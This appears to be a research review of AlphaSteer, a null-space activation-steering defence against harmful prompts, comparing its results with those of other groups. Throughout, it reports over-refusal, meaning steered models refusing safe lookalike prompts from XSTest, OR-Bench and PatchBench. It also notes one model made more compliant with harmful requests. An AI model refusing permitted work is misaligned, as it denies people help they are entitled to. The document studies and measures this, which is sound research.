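In one example in the AlphaSteer paper, a user asks Gemma-2-9B what to feed a sick girlfriend. The unsteered model calls it "lovely" that the user wants to take care of her, and the steered model calls it "so thoughtful". Sheng and colleagues always take the most probable next token, so the wording should differ only if steering changed the activations. The change is harmless here, since both answers go on to suggest sensible foods. But it shows that steering can affect benign prompts, so it matters how large the change gets and for which prompts.

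AlphaSteer can keep its effect on benign prompts small only if three conditions hold. Benign activations must occupy few enough directions to leave a null space. The benign training prompts must cover the directions that the activations of new benign prompts occupy. Harmful prompts must be distinguishable from similar benign prompts in the remaining directions. Sheng and colleagues tested the first two conditions, but most of the evidence on the third comes from other groups, some of which were proposing rival methods.

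### Room for a null space

Sheng and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of H_bH_bᵀ and found that they fall steeply to near zero. This is encouraging, but harmful activations might be just as small in the same directions. Then w would have to be large to reach its target, and it would amplify any remaining benign signal. A better test is to vary the null-space ratio, p, and see how the model behaves, which Sheng and colleagues did on Llama-3.1-8B.

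| p | Directions protected, of 4,096 | Utility | XSTest compliance | Defence success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 67.1 | 92.4 | 48.0 |
| 0.1 | 3,686 | 67.4 | 92.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.3 | 2,867 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| 0.6 | 1,638 | 67.3 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.9 | 410 | 63.4 | 88.4 | 97.9 |
| 0.99 | 41 | 42.1 | 78.0 | 98.8 |

Benign activations do seem to leave plenty of directions free for steering. Protecting only a tenth of the directions lowers utility by less than 4 points, so most of what matters in these activations fits into about 410 dimensions. With only 41 protected directions, the model's score on the math benchmark GSM8K falls from 84% to 33%.

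At p = 0.1, AlphaSteer has only about 410 directions in which to detect harmful prompts, but it still raises defence success from 48% to 82%. On these figures, p = 0.3 looks at least as good for Llama as the usual 0.6. However, differences of a point or two in the MATH and GSM8K scores mean little, because each score is based on 100 questions.

To choose p and the layers to steer, Sheng and colleagues plotted the length of the added vector for benign and harmful prompts and looked for a clear gap. The gap widens as p rises, but the table shows that ordinary performance eventually gets worse. A wide gap means that AlphaSteer steers harmful prompts more strongly than benign ones, but its effect on benign prompts may still be too large to ignore.

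### How well the training prompts cover new ones

Sheng and colleagues measure coverage as the share of a new benign activation's squared length that lies in the protected directions:

coverage = ‖P_k b‖² / ‖b‖²

Here, b is the new activation, and P_k projects it onto the k strongest directions in the benign training sample. With k = 1,638 on Llama, coverage ranged from 0.959 to 0.993 across layers.

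Coverage is measured in squared length, which makes the unprotected part of an activation look smaller. At a coverage of 0.959, 4.1% of the squared length lies outside the protected directions, so the unprotected part is about 20% as long as the full activation. At 0.993, it is still about 8% as long. Activations at a given layer also tend to share a large common component, which almost any sample of prompts would capture. Harmful prompts might therefore have high coverage too, and without their figures for comparison, it is hard to tell how much protection a coverage of 0.96 represents.

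Llama's performance on benign prompts fell when Sheng and colleagues refitted the matrix on smaller benign samples, which gave worse coverage. The original sample had 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, 4,000 from CoCoNot (a dataset about when models should decline a request) and 900 from the MATH training set. With 3,000 benign prompts, Llama's utility dropped from 67.3 to 52.9. XSTest compliance fell from 91.2% to 58%, while GSM8K lost only 6 points. With 1,000 prompts, XSTest compliance was 48%, and the damage spread to mathematics, with MATH at 31% and GSM8K at 46%.

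The run with 1,000 prompts shows most clearly that satisfying the null-space constraint on the training prompts doesn't ensure that new benign prompts stay untouched. A thousand activations span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 directions. All 2,458 directions that AlphaSteer keeps therefore have an eigenvalue of zero, and every benign training prompt gets a score of exactly zero, apart from rounding error. Yet the model still fails to comply with about half of XSTest's safe prompts. Fitting the constraint more exactly would not have helped, because the new prompts had components that the training prompts lacked.

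Defence success rose as the benign sample shrank, reaching 99.7% with 1,000 prompts, presumably because the model was refusing more prompts of every kind. The result for 3,000 prompts is uncertain because the paper gives an average of 98.7%, but the seven scores beside it average 92.1%. Six of those scores match those for the full sample, so someone may have copied the wrong row. The 98.7% average fits the trend better.

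Leaving out a whole subject did much less harm than shrinking the sample. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics prompts, the coverage of mathematics activations fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84% and its MATH score rose from 46% to 48%. The largest loss among the three models was Qwen's 4 points on GSM8K, which could be due to chance with only 100 questions.

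So low coverage isn't always harmful. An uncovered component changes the model's behaviour only if w responds to it, and mathematics problems probably have little in common with harmful requests. XSTest prompts resemble harmful requests more closely, which would explain why XSTest results worsened first when the sample shrank. A developer therefore can't rely on average coverage alone, and needs many benign examples that are close to what the model should refuse.

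### Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones

Some prompts may be so close to the boundary that more data would not separate them. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projected Llama-3.1-8B's activations into three dimensions and found that some jailbreak families partly overlap with benign prompts, including XSTest. But reducing 4,096 dimensions to three can easily hide a difference that w would detect, and the paper warns against reading too much into the plots. Its method scales the model's own layer updates according to how spread out the model's attention is, and uses no refusal direction.

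*TERM* doesn't include AlphaSteer in its main comparison, so that comparison isn't a further test of the method. The paper's jailbreak scores for AdaSteer, CAST, Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote match those in the AdaSteer paper to the nearest percentage point on all three models, so they appear to come from the same runs.

PatchBench, by Canesse and colleagues, tests lookalike prompts directly. The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, narrowed them to 15,314 and ran these through eight open models. For each model, they kept 50 prompts that had drawn a clearly harmful and usable answer. They then had Mistral Large write 29 neighbours for each prompt. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten are benign: five share the original prompt's structure and five reuse its harmful words.

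The benchmark measures the share of harmful prompts and variants that the model refuses, and the share of benign neighbours that it doesn't refuse. Each cell below gives the unsteered model's score first and then AlphaSteer's, except in the last column, which gives the change in accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Harmful refused | Benign not refused | MMLU change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 92.5 | 98.6 → 94.2 | −4.9 |
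| Mistral-7B | 32.2 → 73.2 | 99.2 → 95.8 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 → 87.7 | 97.1 → 73.8 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 → 65.8 | 98.8 → 94.8 | −10.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 → 79.7 | 98.6 → 74.8 | – |

On three of the models, AlphaSteer works roughly as intended, and compliance with benign prompts that resemble harmful ones falls by only about 4 percentage points. On the two Llama models, it falls by more than 23. For Llama-3.1-8B, Canesse and colleagues traced most of the drop to benign prompts that share a harmful prompt's structure, and little of it to those that share its words. The two kinds have equal weight in the score, so if the whole drop came from prompts with shared structure, the model would have begun refusing nearly half of them.

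This helps explain why Sheng and colleagues saw so little over-refusal on the same model. XSTest mainly tests alarming words in harmless requests, and AlphaSteer handles those well in PatchBench too. PatchBench also tests structure. For example, some of its prompts are multiple-choice questions, and their benign neighbours keep that format. If the harmful training prompts share a format that is rare in the benign sample, w can respond to the format as a sign of harm.

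The tuning was reasonably fair to AlphaSteer. Canesse and colleagues weren't promoting a steering method of their own, although a benchmark looks more useful if it finds problems others missed. They drew the benign sample from Alpaca and CoCoNot and fitted the matrix to harmful prompts from their own training data. They chose the steering strength on separate validation prompts, with benign neighbours making up half of the score. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose a strength of 0.5 in magnitude, the same as Sheng and colleagues. When GPT-4o wrote the neighbours instead of Mistral Large, Llama's benign score fell only from 73.8 to 73.2.

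Averaged over the four smaller models, AlphaSteer still left more benign neighbours unrefused (89.7%) than AdaSteer (83.1%), CAST (80.3%) or adding a fixed vector (51.5%). Its result on Llama-3.1-8B was poor, but it was the best of the four methods. On Llama-4-Scout, it had the worst benign score of the four.

The MMLU losses are harder to excuse, because exam questions are very ordinary prompts. AlphaSteer lost 10 points on Mistral and Gemma, so it did not leave benign prompts unchanged, while CAST lost no more than 3.4 points on any of the four models. One likely cause is poor coverage, since Canesse and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, making the prompts long and quite unlike the short instructions in Alpaca. The losses don't follow the same pattern as over-refusal. Llama lost least on MMLU but most on benign neighbours, so a developer who checks only one of the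 two could miss a serious problem with the other.

### Tests by the developers of rival methods

In *LLM-VA* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with their own method on 12 models. They found that models represent whether to answer and whether a prompt is safe along nearly perpendicular directions. They argue that adjusting the strength of refusal therefore affects both benign and harmful prompts. Their method edits the weights so that whether a model answers depends on whether it represents the prompt as safe.

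They count AlphaSteer among the methods that adjust only the strength, but the argument doesn't really apply to it, because the score w · h already makes refusal depend on how harmful the prompt looks. Experiments would need to test whether this dependence is too crude.

In their main result, Zhang and colleagues report that LLM-VA scores 11.45% higher than AlphaSteer on F1, which combines both kinds of mistake. The test prompts come from four datasets, filtered for cases that the original models got wrong, and LLM-VA was fitted to other prompts from the same datasets. Their results on datasets that LLM-VA had not seen are more useful for judging AlphaSteer. These datasets include OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal.

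Averaged over all 12 models, the refusal rate on OR-Bench is 45.3% without steering and 44.7% with AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer raises the rate on eight models and lowers it on four. The rate with AlphaSteer reaches 88.9% on Gemma-2-9B, but that model already refused 80.5% of the prompts without steering.

This average hides a tuning problem. Zhang and colleagues used each method's default settings and, when a paper gave none for a model, used those for a similar model. Sheng and colleagues published steering strengths for only three of the 12 models, and the right strength varies widely between models. On Qwen3-4B, AlphaSteer halved refusals of safe OR-Bench prompts, but it also raised the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the model answered from 1.0% to 33.9%. AlphaSteer was evidently making that model more compliant in general, so the drop in over-refusal shouldn't be counted as a success.

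The results for the three models with published strengths deserve more weight.

| Model | OR-Bench refusals, unsteered | OR-Bench refusals, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6 | 34.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.5 | 88.9 |

Over-refusal rose by 8 to 14 points on all three. Llama's refusals on XSTest also rose, from 16.6% to 27.1%, whereas its compliance in Sheng and colleagues' own test fell by only about a point. Zhang and colleagues stood to benefit if AlphaSteer did badly, but their Llama result is in the same direction as PatchBench's.

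Their tables also list "AlphaSteer+", a variant that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, not an official new version. It protects the model's behaviour on prompts the model already handles correctly. On these three models, it changed OR-Bench refusals by about a point or less, but it also hardly changed the answers to harmful prompts.

AlphaSteer kept 94.5% of the original models' performance on six benchmarks of everyday tasks (grammar, inference, paraphrase, sentiment and mathematics), close to the 95.9% that LLM-VA kept.

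Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, tested AlphaSteer on a different problem, reducing toxic language. They added their classifier, DSAS, to existing steering methods such as contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed vector. They varied the strength of each method and reported the lowest toxicity it reached without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text.

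| Model | Unsteered | AlphaSteer | CAA | CAA with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

The figures are toxicity scores in percent, so lower is better. AlphaSteer scored worse than DSAS on all three models and worse than CAA alone on two of them. Sheng and colleagues found the reverse when they compared AlphaSteer with a fixed refusal direction.

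The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences and two sets of 32 non-toxic ones, while the original work used about 14,900 benign prompts. The activations from 64 non-toxic sentences can define at most 64 directions to protect. Since 1,000 benign prompts were too few for Llama, there was little reason to expect a useful null space from 64. The researchers did try to help AlphaSteer by fitting it to activations averaged over each sentence, which gave better results than using the last token alone.

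They blame overfitting and note that the gap is especially large on Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the three models. Their count of D² parameters is too high for a rank-one matrix, but they are right that the data is scarce. DSAS compresses each activation to five numbers before training its classifier, while w for Qwen2.5-7B has about 2,000 free values to fit to 32 toxic sentences. DSAS is the more sensible choice for a developer with a few dozen examples, but the comparison gives little evidence about which method is better with thousands.

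### Vision-language models

NullSteer, presented at the 2026 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), applies the null-space idea to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Coverage is likely to be harder to achieve for these models because the benign sample would have to represent ordinary photographs, charts and screenshots, together with the questions people ask about them. A text-only sample could leave many of the directions that images use unprotected.
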